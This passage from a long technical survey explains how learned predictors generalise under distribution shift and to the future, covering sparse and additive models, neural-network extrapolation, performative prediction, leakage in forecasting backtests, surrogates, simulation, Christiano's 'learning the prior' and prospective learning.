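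The distributions have to agree on the features of both rules because the learner may have picked up a feature that f does not use, as the reversing rule does with the pixel. They have to agree on how these features occur together, not just on each one separately. Suppose f is the feature x₁, and another feature x₂ always equals x₁ in training. The rule x₂ then fits perfectly. If the two become independent in the target, with each still equal to 1 half the time, x₂ is wrong on half the cases. Because x₂ is just as sparse as x₁, sparsity does not protect against spurious features such as the roadside texture in the game engine.

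When the relevant features shift only somewhat, Aaronson and colleagues combine sparsity with overlap. The weight ratio then has to be positive only on the features that f and h use, which number at most 2k. In the example where each feature shifts by a factor of 1.25, six relevant features give a combined factor of about 3.8, instead of 87 for all the features.

They also tested sparsity on 2024 US census data. They trained a logistic regression on 80% of a set of 81,451 Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested it on the other 20% and on 58,797 Texans. The data had 711 columns, and a penalty controlled how many the model used. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on high and low earners.

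| Columns used (average of five runs) | Accuracy on new Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.2% | 83.3% |
| 42 | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Beyond about 100 columns, the model began to use columns whose frequencies differed more between the states, and accuracy in Texas fell. The paper describes this as an association, because it measured shifts in single columns and the theorem concerns joint distributions. Tuning on Californian data would not have found the best setting for Texas, because accuracy on new Californians was highest at 449 columns. But using 449 columns would have lowered accuracy in Texas by only 0.6 points, and the steep drop came when there was almost no penalty.

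An engineer can check from training data whether a sparse rule fits and see which features it uses. The engineer then has to judge whether those features will keep their joint distribution in the target, which is easier for three features than for a thousand. The engineer still does not know which features the correct rule uses.

### Does sparsity depend on the language of description?

A rule that uses one feature under one description can use many under another, as Goodman argued with "grue". This is also a practical problem because the first layer of a neural network typically mixes all the input features. In a photo, no single input feature represents "cat", which depends on thousands of pixels.

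Aaronson and colleagues respond with subspace juntas. A k-subspace junta is a rule of the form g(Wx), where the matrix W reduces the n features to k weighted sums and g turns those sums into a label. Rotating the coordinates changes W but not k. The guarantee carries over if the two distributions agree on the subspace spanned by the weighted sums of both the correct rule and the learned one.

With this freedom, the VC dimension and the required sample size grow in proportion to n instead of its logarithm, so going from 1,000 features to a million multiplies the required sample by about a thousand. This growth is unavoidable because plain linear classifiers are 1-subspace juntas and already have a VC dimension of about n. The bound also requires restrictions on g, because if g is a square wave that alternates between 0 and 1, the class has infinite VC dimension even though g is fixed. The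 bound covers functions g built from a limited number of polynomial inequalities, which include ReLU networks used as classifiers.

Subspace juntas remove the dependence on rotations, but Goodman's redescription is not a rotation. In the photo example, let x stand for the animal and y for the pixel. The reversing rule x ⊕ y is 1 exactly when x + y = 1, or equivalently when x + y lies between 0.5 and 1.5. This rule and the animal rule therefore each depend on a single weighted sum, so counting weighted sums does not favour either one. "Grue" can also be written as an interval on one weighted sum of the time and the kind of stone.

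A learner could break the tie by preferring a single cut-off to an interval, which favours the animal rule. But if we describe the photos by y and z = x ⊕ y, the reversing rule needs only a single cut-off on z, and the animal rule needs an interval. The theorem holds under either description, so the reason for expecting a learner to pick the right rule has to come from the choice of features.

### A known functional form

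Extrapolation is easy when the form of the rule is known and simple. Two exact points determine a straight line even far outside the range of the data. For non-linear rules, Dong and Ma looked for conditions under which any two functions in a class that agree on the training distribution must also agree on the target. Under mild conditions, two-layer neural networks do not guarantee this once the target's support extends beyond the training support, because some pair of networks agrees perfectly on the training support and differs greatly outside it.

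Additive functions do better. These have the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), where f₁ and f₂ can be any functions at all. Suppose a model predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital from age group and ward, and the training data contain three of the four combinations:

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 2 days | 3 days |
| Older patients | 5 days | No data |

If the effects of age and ward are additive, moving from ward A to ward B adds one day to every patient's stay, so older patients in ward B stay 6 days. Overlap gives no guarantee here, because r is 0 when the target contains only the missing combination.

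Dong and Ma prove that this works for larger tables under two conditions. Every row and column in the target must also occur in training, and the training data must not split into separate blocks. If the hospital had put all younger patients in ward A and all older ones in ward B, the data could not separate the effect of age from that of the ward. One could add any number to the effect of being younger and subtract it from the effect of ward A without changing any fitted value. If the training data form a single block, 19 well-chosen cells in a table of ten rows and ten columns determine the other 81.

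Their theorem also limits how much errors can grow. For two additive functions, let τ be the largest possible ratio of their mean squared difference on the target to that on the training distribution. Then

τ ≤ 2M / c,

where M is the largest factor by which any single row or column becomes more common, and c measures how well the table is connected (it is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the training frequencies, and is 0 when the table splits into blocks). In the hospital example, with the three observed cells equally common and a target made up entirely of the fourth, M is 3, c is 0.5 and the bound is 12. The true value is 9, because the prediction is 5 + 3 − 2 and errors of one day in each of the three numbers can add up to three days.

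For continuous features, Dong and Ma need stronger assumptions, including Gaussian distributions. Their example is a model trained to predict lightning storms on the west coast of the United States and then used on the east coast. Rain tends to coincide with winter cold in the west, but much less so in the east, so the combinations of rain and temperature differ even though the range of each is similar. They tested the idea only on synthetic data.

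In *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024), Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues extend the approach to images. They consider pictures of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land, with no waterbirds on land in training. Ordinary training assigns zero probability to any combination missing from the training data. Their method assumes that, apart from a constant for each combination, the log-probability of a picture is the sum of one term for the bird and one for the background. The missing combination then follows from the other three: landbird on land, minus landbird on water, plus waterbird on water. They prove that, under this assumption, a model can generalise to exactly those combinations that can be written as weighted sums of the training combinations, with weights that add up to 1.

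Additivity fails when features interact, as when two drugs are harmless separately but dangerous together. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) adds interaction terms to predict the effects of drug combinations from responses to single drugs. It replaces pure additivity with an assumption about how noise enters the data, but still requires each drug's dose to lie in the range seen in training. *SEDGE* (2026), which generates data to meet new combinations of specifications, likewise requires each individual value to have appeared before. In its survey of this literature, *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) finds that each guarantee holds only under a specific structure.

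Training data can partly test additivity. An engineer with data from several wards and age groups can hide one observed combination, predict it from the rest, and compare the prediction with the actual data. A large error refutes the assumption, while a small error supports it only for combinations like the hidden one. The combination missing from the data may be different, because it may be missing for a reason, such as doctors avoiding a dangerous pair of drugs.

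### What neural networks do far from their data

Training a neural network imposes a functional form outside the training data even if the engineer assumes none, because the network produces an output for those inputs too. Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off at most once along a straight path away from the origin. After the last switch, the output changes linearly along that path.

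Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the outputs of ReLU networks become nearly linear along any direction from the origin almost immediately outside the training range. Straight lines fitted to the outputs there explained more than 99% of the variation. They also proved, for very wide two-layer networks trained in very small steps, that the slope approaches its limit at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin.

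Such networks therefore fail to extrapolate most curved functions. If a network learned x² between −1 and 1 and then continued at the slope it had reached at x = 1, it would predict about 5 at x = 3 instead of 9. In the experiments, the networks also failed to extrapolate cosines and square roots.

The neural networks that Xu and colleagues tested extrapolated linear functions, provided the training data extended in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one feature was constant in training or when some features took only positive values. Linear regression would need only enough variation in each feature, but a network can represent many other functions that fit the same data. Xu and colleagues relate this to spurious correlations. If camels appear only in deserts, for example, some directions are missing from the data.

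A designer can build the nonlinear part of a rule into the network and leave only a linear part to learn. For example, the shortest route to a point on a map can be found by repeatedly adding each neighbouring point's distance to the length of the connecting road and keeping the smallest sum. A network with the minimum built in only has to learn the addition. Xu and colleagues found that such networks worked on maps with unfamiliar structures and road lengths, while networks that summed over neighbours did not. In a second task, the network predicted how bodies move under gravity, and giving it each pair's gravitational term as an input improved its predictions for unfamiliar masses and distances. These choices mattered much less within the training range, so ordinary test scores would not have shown their value.

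A network can fail to learn even a very simple regularity. In *Bridging Physics-based and Data-driven modeling for Learning Dynamical Systems* (2020), a sequence model was given the first 30 steps of a sine curve and predicted the next 30. Its typical error was 0.012 on new curves like those in training and 1.242 on the same curves shifted up by 1, an error larger than the amplitude of a standard sine wave. Subtracting each curve's first value from the input would have made the shifted curves identical to the originals, and adding it back to the prediction would have restored the level. But the designer would have to know that the level doesn't matter, and can't learn this from training curves that all have the same level.

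If the date is an input, every future case has a date that the training data do not contain, so even the additive guarantee, which needs each individual input value to have occurred in training, does not apply. The engineer has to assume how the outcome depends on the date, for instance that it doesn't, that it follows a straight line or that it repeats every year. All three assumptions can fit the same short record and still lead to different predictions for the next decade.

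## Why can data about the future not be collected, and what can stand in for them?

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used two sets of questions to describe the problem. The first, D, contains forecasting questions from the last few years with their outcomes. The second, D*, contains questions about the coming years whose answers matter for planning. The usual approach is to fit a neural network to D and apply it to D*, so the network's inductive bias determines how it extrapolates from the past to the future. Training on answers to D* would avoid this, but nobody has those answers. Researchers have tried several substitutes, each of which requires its own assumption.

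### Four obstacles

Scoring a ten-year forecast made today means waiting until 2036. Old records help, but thirty years of history contain only three ten-year windows that do not overlap. Starting a window in every possible year gives 21, but neighbouring windows share nine of their ten years. If changes in different years are independent, averaging all 21 windows estimates the typical ten-year change about as precisely as 2.5 separate windows would. This is fewer than three because the first and last years of the record fall into few windows. The PAC guarantee for a million predictors required 1,842 independent examples, which would take 18,420 years to collect at ten years each.

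A single window can contain thousands of questions, but one large event may settle many of them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the 2024 US presidential election, which influenced many political and economic questions about 2025. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand questions measure a forecaster's average error about as precisely as ten independent ones. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several periods, each with its own starting date, so that a lucky guess about one election improves the results for only one period.

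The inputs may not exist yet either. Next year's X-rays will show patients who are not yet ill, and many questions asked in 2035 will be about companies, laws and products that do not exist yet. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a small language model with a 2024 data cutoff about Claude Code, a programming tool released in February 2025, and its answer was made up. Domain adaptation needs at least some unlabelled target inputs, so it cannot begin until they exist.

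Events that matter most for planning are often rare, and some are too dangerous to stage. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, a thirty-year record has a 74% chance of containing no examples. Common scoring methods also give rare events little weight. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Paleka and colleagues consider a test with fifty questions about events that have a 50% chance and fifty about events that have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every 5% event perfectly but can't improve on a 50% forecast for the others scores about 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the average frequency of the 5% events but does somewhat better on the 50% events gets a better score, about 0.10.

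The fourth obstacle is that using a model can change what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction*. Suppose a hospital publishes a forecast of next Monday's emergency visits. Without a forecast, 100 people would come, but one person stays away for every two visits predicted, so a forecast of p leads to 100 − 0.5p visits. A forecast based on old records would be 100, and 50 people would come. The records are accurate, but they date from before the hospital published forecasts, so they don't show how a forecast affects visits.

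The usual remedy is to retrain on the new data and repeat. Let T(θ) be the target distribution that arises when a model with parameters θ is in use, and let ℓ be the loss. Each round then chooses the model that would have done best on the data produced under the previous one:

θ_(i+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from T(θ_i).

In the example, the forecasts go from 100 to 50, 75 and 62.5, and settle at 66.7, where forecast and outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) explains that a stable model may not be the best one, because another model may have lower loss on the data that its own use produces by making outcomes easier to predict.

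Retraining settles in the example because the forecast has only a moderate influence. If every predicted visit kept one person away, the forecasts would alternate between 100 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues proved conditions for convergence, and a later survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes a similar result for generative models trained partly on their own output, provided that output is a small enough share of the training data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proved that suitably regularised retraining can settle even under strong influence if there is a stable signal, roughly a part of the pattern that persists whatever the model does. In all of these results, each round of training needs a new round of outcomes. The hospital's error halves every week, but if outcomes took ten years to arrive, three halvings would take thirty years.

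### Backtests on past questions

A backtest avoids the wait by starting from a past date. A developer in 2026 gives a model questions from 2023, supplies only documents written before the questions, and compares the answers with what happened. This copies the real task only if the model has no later information, which can enter through the questions, the documents or the model itself.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate the first route with a question that someone could have asked in 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can rule out "yes", because the Queen would have turned 100 in 2026 and the examiner could not yet have confirmed it. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known data set, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way. Developers who write questions from news reports after the events create another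 bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. On one such data set, even weak classifiers reached an accuracy above 80%.

Documents leak later information more often. Many developers rely on a search engine's date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested two such filters on resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. They set each filter to the day the question opened and had a language model grade the pages for later information.

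| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages fetched | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Questions with at least one page containing major later information | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Some pages contained material added after they were published. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article had a link in its margin to news of a December 2023 launch. Other pages gave the wrong date for their last update. A page can also reveal the answer through what it omits, as when a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 mentions no war.

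To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues gave a model 93 questions from 2025, after its training data ended. With clean pages, it had a Brier score of 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. With pages containing major leaks, it scored 0.108. They had picked questions for which some page revealed the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller. The same model was also the grader and the forecaster, although its grades agreed well with those of human annotators.

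Even after leaky pages are removed, the search engine's choice of pages can still reflect later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. The pages could be old, but the ranking probably reflected later interest. Paleka and colleagues suggest using an older or simpler search method, though it gives worse results.

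The model itself is the hardest part to clean, because its training data may contain the outcomes. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), instructing a model to ignore everything after a certain date does not work, because language models cannot reliably identify when a fact became available. Developers therefore often compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, and treat better scores before the cutoff as a sign of leakage.

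Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this check fails. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least thirty days after each model's cutoff, so that no outcome could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. A model's training data are legitimately more informative about the months near its cutoff and become outdated with time, which produces the same pattern as leakage.

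They also proved that scores alone cannot separate forecasting skill from leakage. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff. Its score without leakage could be anything from 0.15 to 1, however many questions one adds. Even a partial leak can distort a score badly. If the model's forecast without leakage would be 30% and the event happened, its Brier score would be 0.49. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, lowers the score to about 0.12. That reduction is three quarters of what perfect recall would give.

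Zhang and Stadie tested this by deliberately putting outcomes in the training data. They trained two copies of a language model on the same 95 million tokens (pieces of words), except that invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and left them out for the other. The first copy had no advantage on questions for which its reports gave no outcome. Where the reports did give the outcome, its Brier score was about 0.01 better with one report per question and 0.063 better with 64.

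Leakage in real models can be measured with an outside reference. Honest skill should change gradually over time, while memory of outcomes stops at the training cutoff, so a sudden drop in performance there suggests leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared four leading models with models that had later cutoffs and found no significant drop at the four models' cutoffs, but these tests could easily have missed effects below 0.05 to 0.11. When they compared GPT-5.5 with live forecasts from related models, they found a drop of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. Subtracting this number from GPT-5.5's score would not give its honest skill, because the measured drop in the experiment with planted leaks was about twice the true average effect.

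Another remedy is to train a new model only on text from before the test period. Yan and colleagues trained twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and had them rate 61,290 headlines as good or bad for a company's share price. When each model rated only headlines from the year after its cutoff, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the return was 0.330 percentage points higher. The models had similar designs and amounts of training data, so Yan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the 2024 model having been trained on text from the period it was rating.

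Language models trained only on text from before a cutoff date are much weaker than the ones whose forecasts people want to use. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports dated models with up to 4 billion parameters whose language skills approach those of Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B, which are themselves small. Text is scarce for earlier cutoffs. For *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues had 54 billion tokens of old books and records, and their model correctly answered 43.3% of a set of easy science questions. A modern model with just over half as many parameters scored 77.4%. Collections of old text can also contain information from after the cutoff. Luo and colleagues mention an earlier model with a 1930 cutoff that correctly named the US president in 1936, and they removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from their own texts to prevent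 such leaks.

Live tests avoid leakage altogether by asking questions that nobody can answer yet. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, though the comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in a seasonal Metaculus tournament, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professionals outscored the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points.

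The good backtest scores of recent systems therefore don't come from memory alone. But these contests measure skill only over weeks or months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that research concentrates on short-term forecasts because nobody wants to wait fifty years for a result. It mentions one study of forecasts over twenty-five years, which covered only human forecasters.

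Backtests are also harder to use for training than for testing. Developers can reset a bot, unlike a human forecaster, and rerun it on the same snapshot of old data. But once the model's weights have learned from the answers, it can carry knowledge of later events into other questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on "Who will win the election?" and then on "Who will win the primaries?", where the first answer gives away the second. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but the model then practises only short-range forecasting, because it already knows about recent events when it reaches each new question.

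### Short-term surrogates

When an outcome takes ten years to observe, researchers can measure something related that changes sooner, which statisticians call a surrogate. Suppose a job-training programme raises the share of participants in work after one year from 50% to 60%. In older records, 80% of people who were in work after one year were in work after ten, compared with 40% of the others. Without the programme, the expected ten-year employment rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%. With it, the rate is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%, so the estimated long-term effect is 4 percentage points.

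In general, for an action a, a surrogate M and a long-term outcome Y, the estimate is

E[Y | a] = Σ_m E[Y | M = m] · Pr[M = m | a].

The last factor comes from a short, ideally randomised experiment with the new programme, and the other comes from old records. The formula is correct if the action makes no further difference to the long-term outcome among people with the same value of the surrogate, and if the relation between surrogate and outcome is the same now as in the old records.

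The first requirement fails if the programme affects later employment in some other way. If it gave people a certificate that helped them find work in year five, the estimate of 4 points would be too low. It would be too high if the programme pushed people into temporary jobs that soon ended. The estimate can even have the wrong sign. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased the death rate among heart attack survivors. Doctors had used the drugs because irregular heartbeats predicted death.

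The second requirement is the covariate shift assumption again, with the surrogate as the input. In 2026, records linking the first year to the tenth exist only for people whose first year was about 2017 or earlier. A surrogate removes the ten-year wait for each new programme, but does not show whether the labour market still works as it did then.

Success at short-range forecasting can be an unreliable stand-in for success at long-range forecasting. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, warns that people who practise on short-term questions may learn habits that mislead them on longer ones, such as expecting things to change slowly. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each month, "it won't happen" is right 99% of the time over one month but only 30% of the time over ten years. A forecaster with this habit would do well in a contest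 with monthly questions but could still be a poor guide to the next decade.

### Simulation with randomised settings

A simulator can produce as many labelled examples as needed, including examples of rare events. But it may differ from reality in ways that a model learns to exploit, as when a game engine drew every roadside with the same texture. A common defence, called domain randomisation, is to vary whatever the designer cannot copy exactly. In 2017, Josh Tobin and co-workers at OpenAI and Berkeley trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated images with random textures and varied lighting and camera positions. The textures looked nothing like those in a real room, but the network located objects in real photographs to within about 1.5 centimetres.

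The method removes shortcuts. If the texture changes from picture to picture, it no longer predicts where the object is, so the network has to use the object's shape. If the simulation is varied enough, a real photograph may look like one more variation. This is the overlap assumption from the previous section, with the simulator as the training distribution. It can hold for a table because designers know how light and solid shapes behave, and they can quickly check the result on a real table.

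For a forecast about society, the simulator would have to contain every mechanism that affects the answer, including people's reactions to the forecasts if they will act on them. Randomising the simulator's settings cannot add a mechanism that the designer left out. The range for each setting must also include the true value. If there are twenty settings, and each range has an independent 95% chance of including the true value, the chance that all twenty do is only 36%. Wider ranges raise that chance, but they also spread the training data over more worlds that will never exist.

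Simulators are more clearly useful for testing a forecaster's method. Astral Codex Ten describes work at the Forecasting Research Institute with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times. About 385 replays are enough to estimate the probability of an outcome to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, whereas history happens only once. The replays let researchers check whether an AI can distinguish what a decision causes from what merely tends to accompany it. The article reports no results yet and presents the approach only as a source of preliminary evidence, because the real world is harder to forecast than the game.

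### Learning the prior

Christiano's own proposal uses human judgement as the substitute. People have beliefs about how the past bears on the future, and he suggested using those beliefs in place of a neural network's inductive bias. He called this "learning the prior", and it is also known as imitative generalisation.

Beth Barnes explains the method in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* with photos of dogs. In the labelled set D, every husky stands on snow. In the unlabelled set D*, some stand on grass. A network trained on D might learn that a white lower half of the picture means "husky". A person who didn't know the breeds would still think "husky" far more likely to refer to a kind of dog than to a white background, and the method is designed to use that judgement.

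The procedure centres on a text Z that contains instructions or background knowledge, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". Prior(Z) is the probability that a person assigns to Z before seeing the data, and f(y|x,Z) is the probability that they assign to label y for input x, taking Z as true. The procedure has four steps.

1. People judge how plausible different texts are, and how likely different labels are given a text. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement.
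2. A search looks for the text Z* with the highest value of log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y|x,Z), where the sum runs over all examples (x, y) in D. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge those too, and the networks train on the new judgements.
3. People receive Z* and use it to label a random sample of inputs from D*.
4. A network learns from these labels and then labels the rest of D*.

The objective in step 2 is Bayes' rule in logarithms. The probability of Z after seeing D is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of each label in D given Z, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. A person judges one example at a time, so nobody has to read all of D. For planning questions, Christiano imagined a Z of a few pages, with explicit models for extrapolating trends, some background assumptions and estimates of important quantities. Past outcomes would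 show which set of assumptions worked best.

Suppose people find the text about wolf-like dogs 200 times as plausible as the text about white pixels. If both fit D equally well, the odds remain 200 to 1 however large D is, and Z* will describe the dogs. But suppose the text about white pixels gives each correct label a probability of 0.95 and the text about dogs gives it 0.90, perhaps because snow is easier to describe than a breed. After about a hundred photos, this advantage cancels the human prior. The method therefore needs a text that describes the right rule and fits D almost as well as the best text describing a wrong one.

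Steps 3 and 4 remove the distribution shift from the network's task. People label a random sample of D*, and the network labels other cases from D*, so the PAC guarantee applies. It limits how often the network disagrees with the people, though not how often the people are wrong. Generalisation from D to D* now depends on human beliefs and on Z*, where people can at least read and criticise the assumptions.

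An obvious objection is that searching through long texts is much harder than adjusting a network's weights, because the search has no gradient to follow. Some knowledge is also very hard to put into words. Christiano called this an interesting research problem and was fairly optimistic that researchers would solve it unless it proved impossible. He suggested having people propose texts and training a network to imitate them. Barnes calls the method a research proposal more than an algorithm. One of her suggestions is to let Z be a neural network with notes on what each part detects. Someone could wrongly label a snow detector as a husky detector, but people might notice that ears and fur had no effect on it and judge the notes implausible.

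Another objection is that the forecasts can be no better than those of a person with a few pages of notes, while a network trained directly on D may have learned far more. Christiano wanted to let Z grow to the size of a library. People would consult it with the help of models that break a question into smaller ones, or that debate the answer and cite only the relevant passages. But judging whether the whole library is plausible is harder than using it, because Prior(Z) depends on every part and a person sees only a few. Christiano later became less confident, writing that to compete with an ordinary network, Z might have to look a lot like the network's weights, and that making it usable by people seemed really hard.

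People's beliefs about the future can also be wrong. Astral Codex Ten reports that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI then solved one. They usually start from how often something happened in the past and adjust a little, which works badly when a field speeds up. That miss alone is weak evidence, since one in twenty events forecast at 5% should happen, and the yearly misses may share a single cause. But a Z* chosen by people with the same habits would probably have contained the same mistake.

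Another objection is that training can miss rare failures. Suppose a network learns from N human answers and then answers 10N more questions, with a 1/(10N) chance of a catastrophic answer each time. It has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers in training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that the method limits only the average error and that rare failures would need something else, such as a form of adversarial training (searching for inputs on which the network fails). He replied that without the method one could not even begin to deal with them, because nobody would know which answers to D* were good or bad.

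Step 3 also needs a sample of the inputs. Planners can draw one from the questions about 2035 that they can write today, but not from questions that people will first think of in 2035, or from next year's X-rays. People would have to label samples of those inputs as they arrive, which is much faster than waiting for outcomes but can begin only after the model is deployed.

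## Can a learner anticipate how the distribution will change?

Timestamped training examples show how a distribution has changed so far, and a learner might be able to extrapolate the pattern. *Prospective Learning* (Future Learning Collective, 2022) proposed a theory of learning built on this idea. It conjectured that ordinary methods can handle some sequences of distributions, that others require a learner to model the change, and that the rest are too complicated to anticipate from any finite record.

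### A predictor for every future time

De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Learning*, worked the proposal out mathematically. They treat the data as a stochastic process, a random mechanism that produces one example after another and may behave differently at different times. At time t, the learner has seen the examples up to t and returns a separate predictor h_s for every future time s. Its prospective risk is its expected average loss over the whole future, given the record so far:

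R_t(h) = E[average of ℓ(h_s(x_s), y_s) over all s > t | data up to t].

Suppose a clinic sees screening patients on odd days and referred patients on even days, and that 20% of the screening patients and 80% of the referred patients are ill. The learner knows only the date and must predict the diagnosis of one patient a day. Half of all patients are ill, so a rule that ignores the date is wrong half the time. A learner that discovers the alternation predicts "healthy" on odd days and "ill" on even days, and is wrong 20% of the time. No learner can do better without more information about the patients. In simulations, learners that knew less about the pattern at the start also reached 20%, but they needed more data.

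Ordinary training can find such a pattern if time is one of the inputs. A network learns to predict y_s from the input x_s and the time s, and to predict at a later time, it receives that time with the new input. De Silva and colleagues proved that, for a finite family of possible processes, a version of this method approaches the lowest achievable risk as the record grows. The proof requires the hypothesis class, which now contains sequences of predictors, to come arbitrarily close to the best possible sequence. It also requires that, for every sequence in the class, the loss on the record become a reliable guide to future loss.

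The second condition replaces the PAC requirement of a single distribution. A clinic that keeps its timetable satisfies it. The theorem guarantees little about any particular date, as the "grue" example shows. The green and grue hypotheses about emeralds are both sequences of predictors, and they have the same loss on every record that ends before 2030. A learner that allows for both can eventually tell them apart, but only after 2030.

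If a process repeats with a known period, the number of examples needed to learn it grows at most in proportion to the period. With one example a day, a yearly cycle may therefore take up to about 52 times as long to learn as a weekly one.

### How far ahead a pattern reaches

In a Markov chain, each value depends only on the one before it. Suppose a label is 0 or 1 and switches to the other value each day with probability 0.9. Someone who knows today's label can predict the opposite for tomorrow and be wrong 10% of the time. For a forecast k days ahead, the lowest possible error is (1 − 0.8^k)/2:

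| Days ahead | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible error | 10% | 18% | 34% | 45% | 49% |

Averaged over an endless future, the error is 1/2, which is no better than guessing, even for a forecaster who knows the process exactly. De Silva and colleagues therefore also consider a discounted risk, in which each day counts 0.9 times as much as the day before it. The lowest achievable value is then

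1/2 − (0.1 × 0.8) / (2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8)) = 0.357.

Discounting makes the distant days count for less, but they are as hard to predict as before.

The clinic and the chain can look alike in a short record because neighbouring labels usually differ in both. An unusual patient at the clinic has no effect on the timetable, whereas a missed switch in the chain reverses the pattern for every day that follows. Forecasts for the chain are therefore almost worthless after three weeks, but someone who mistook it for a timetable would expect them to stay accurate for years.

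De Silva and colleagues found the same difference in an experiment where a chain of this kind decided which of two image-labelling tasks came next. Networks with and without time as an input did equally well in the long run, because a fixed predictor was already as good as any. Returning the chain to the first task every ten steps made the process follow a regular schedule. The network with time as an input then approached the lowest possible error, but the one without it did not.

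### Tests on images, and the choice of a clock

De Silva and colleagues ran their main tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photos. They divided the ten classes of each set into four overlapping tasks (classes 1–5, 4–7, 6–9 and 8–10) and renumbered the labels within each task. A picture from class 4 therefore had the label 4 in the first task and the label 1 in the second. The task changed every ten steps, so a full cycle took 40. Random guessing gave an error of 74.2%.

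Over sequences of 50,000 images, the networks with time as an input came close to the lowest possible error. Three methods without it did far worse: ordinary training on all past data, and two methods that keep updating a network as examples arrive. No fixed predictor could have succeeded, because the same picture had different correct labels at different times.

The networks received time as 25 pairs of sine and cosine waves, with periods of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50 steps. One period was 40 steps, exactly the length of the cycle, so the designers had already supplied a pair of waves that matched it. Attaching the waves to the CIFAR-10 pictures instead of to a later layer raised the error by almost 20 percentage points.

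A follow-up, *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025), compared two clocks, one built from waves and the other from powers of time (t, t², t³ and so on), on two simple processes. In one process, the labels swapped every ten steps. In the other, the inputs and the boundary between the two labels moved steadily upwards. Waves worked best for the swapping labels. Powers of time worked best for the steady trend but failed on the swapping labels. An engineer who chooses a clock is therefore assuming something about how the outcome depends on the date.

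With the right clock, the network needed about 250 examples to learn the swapping labels. It needed nearly ten times as many when it could see each example only once, as in a system with no room to store old data.

The same idea works for decisions. In *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control*, Bai, Acharyya and colleagues (2025) simulated an agent on a track of seven cells, where rewards appeared alternately at two places and then faded. To do well, the agent had to leave one place before its reward ran out and reach the other as the next reward appeared. After 200 practice steps, it learned the best route within 20 more. Standard reinforcement learning methods, which learn by trial and error, never found this route unless they were given time as an input, and even then they needed far more experience. The rewards followed a strict schedule, so the result is only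 weak evidence of how the approach would perform in less regular surroundings.

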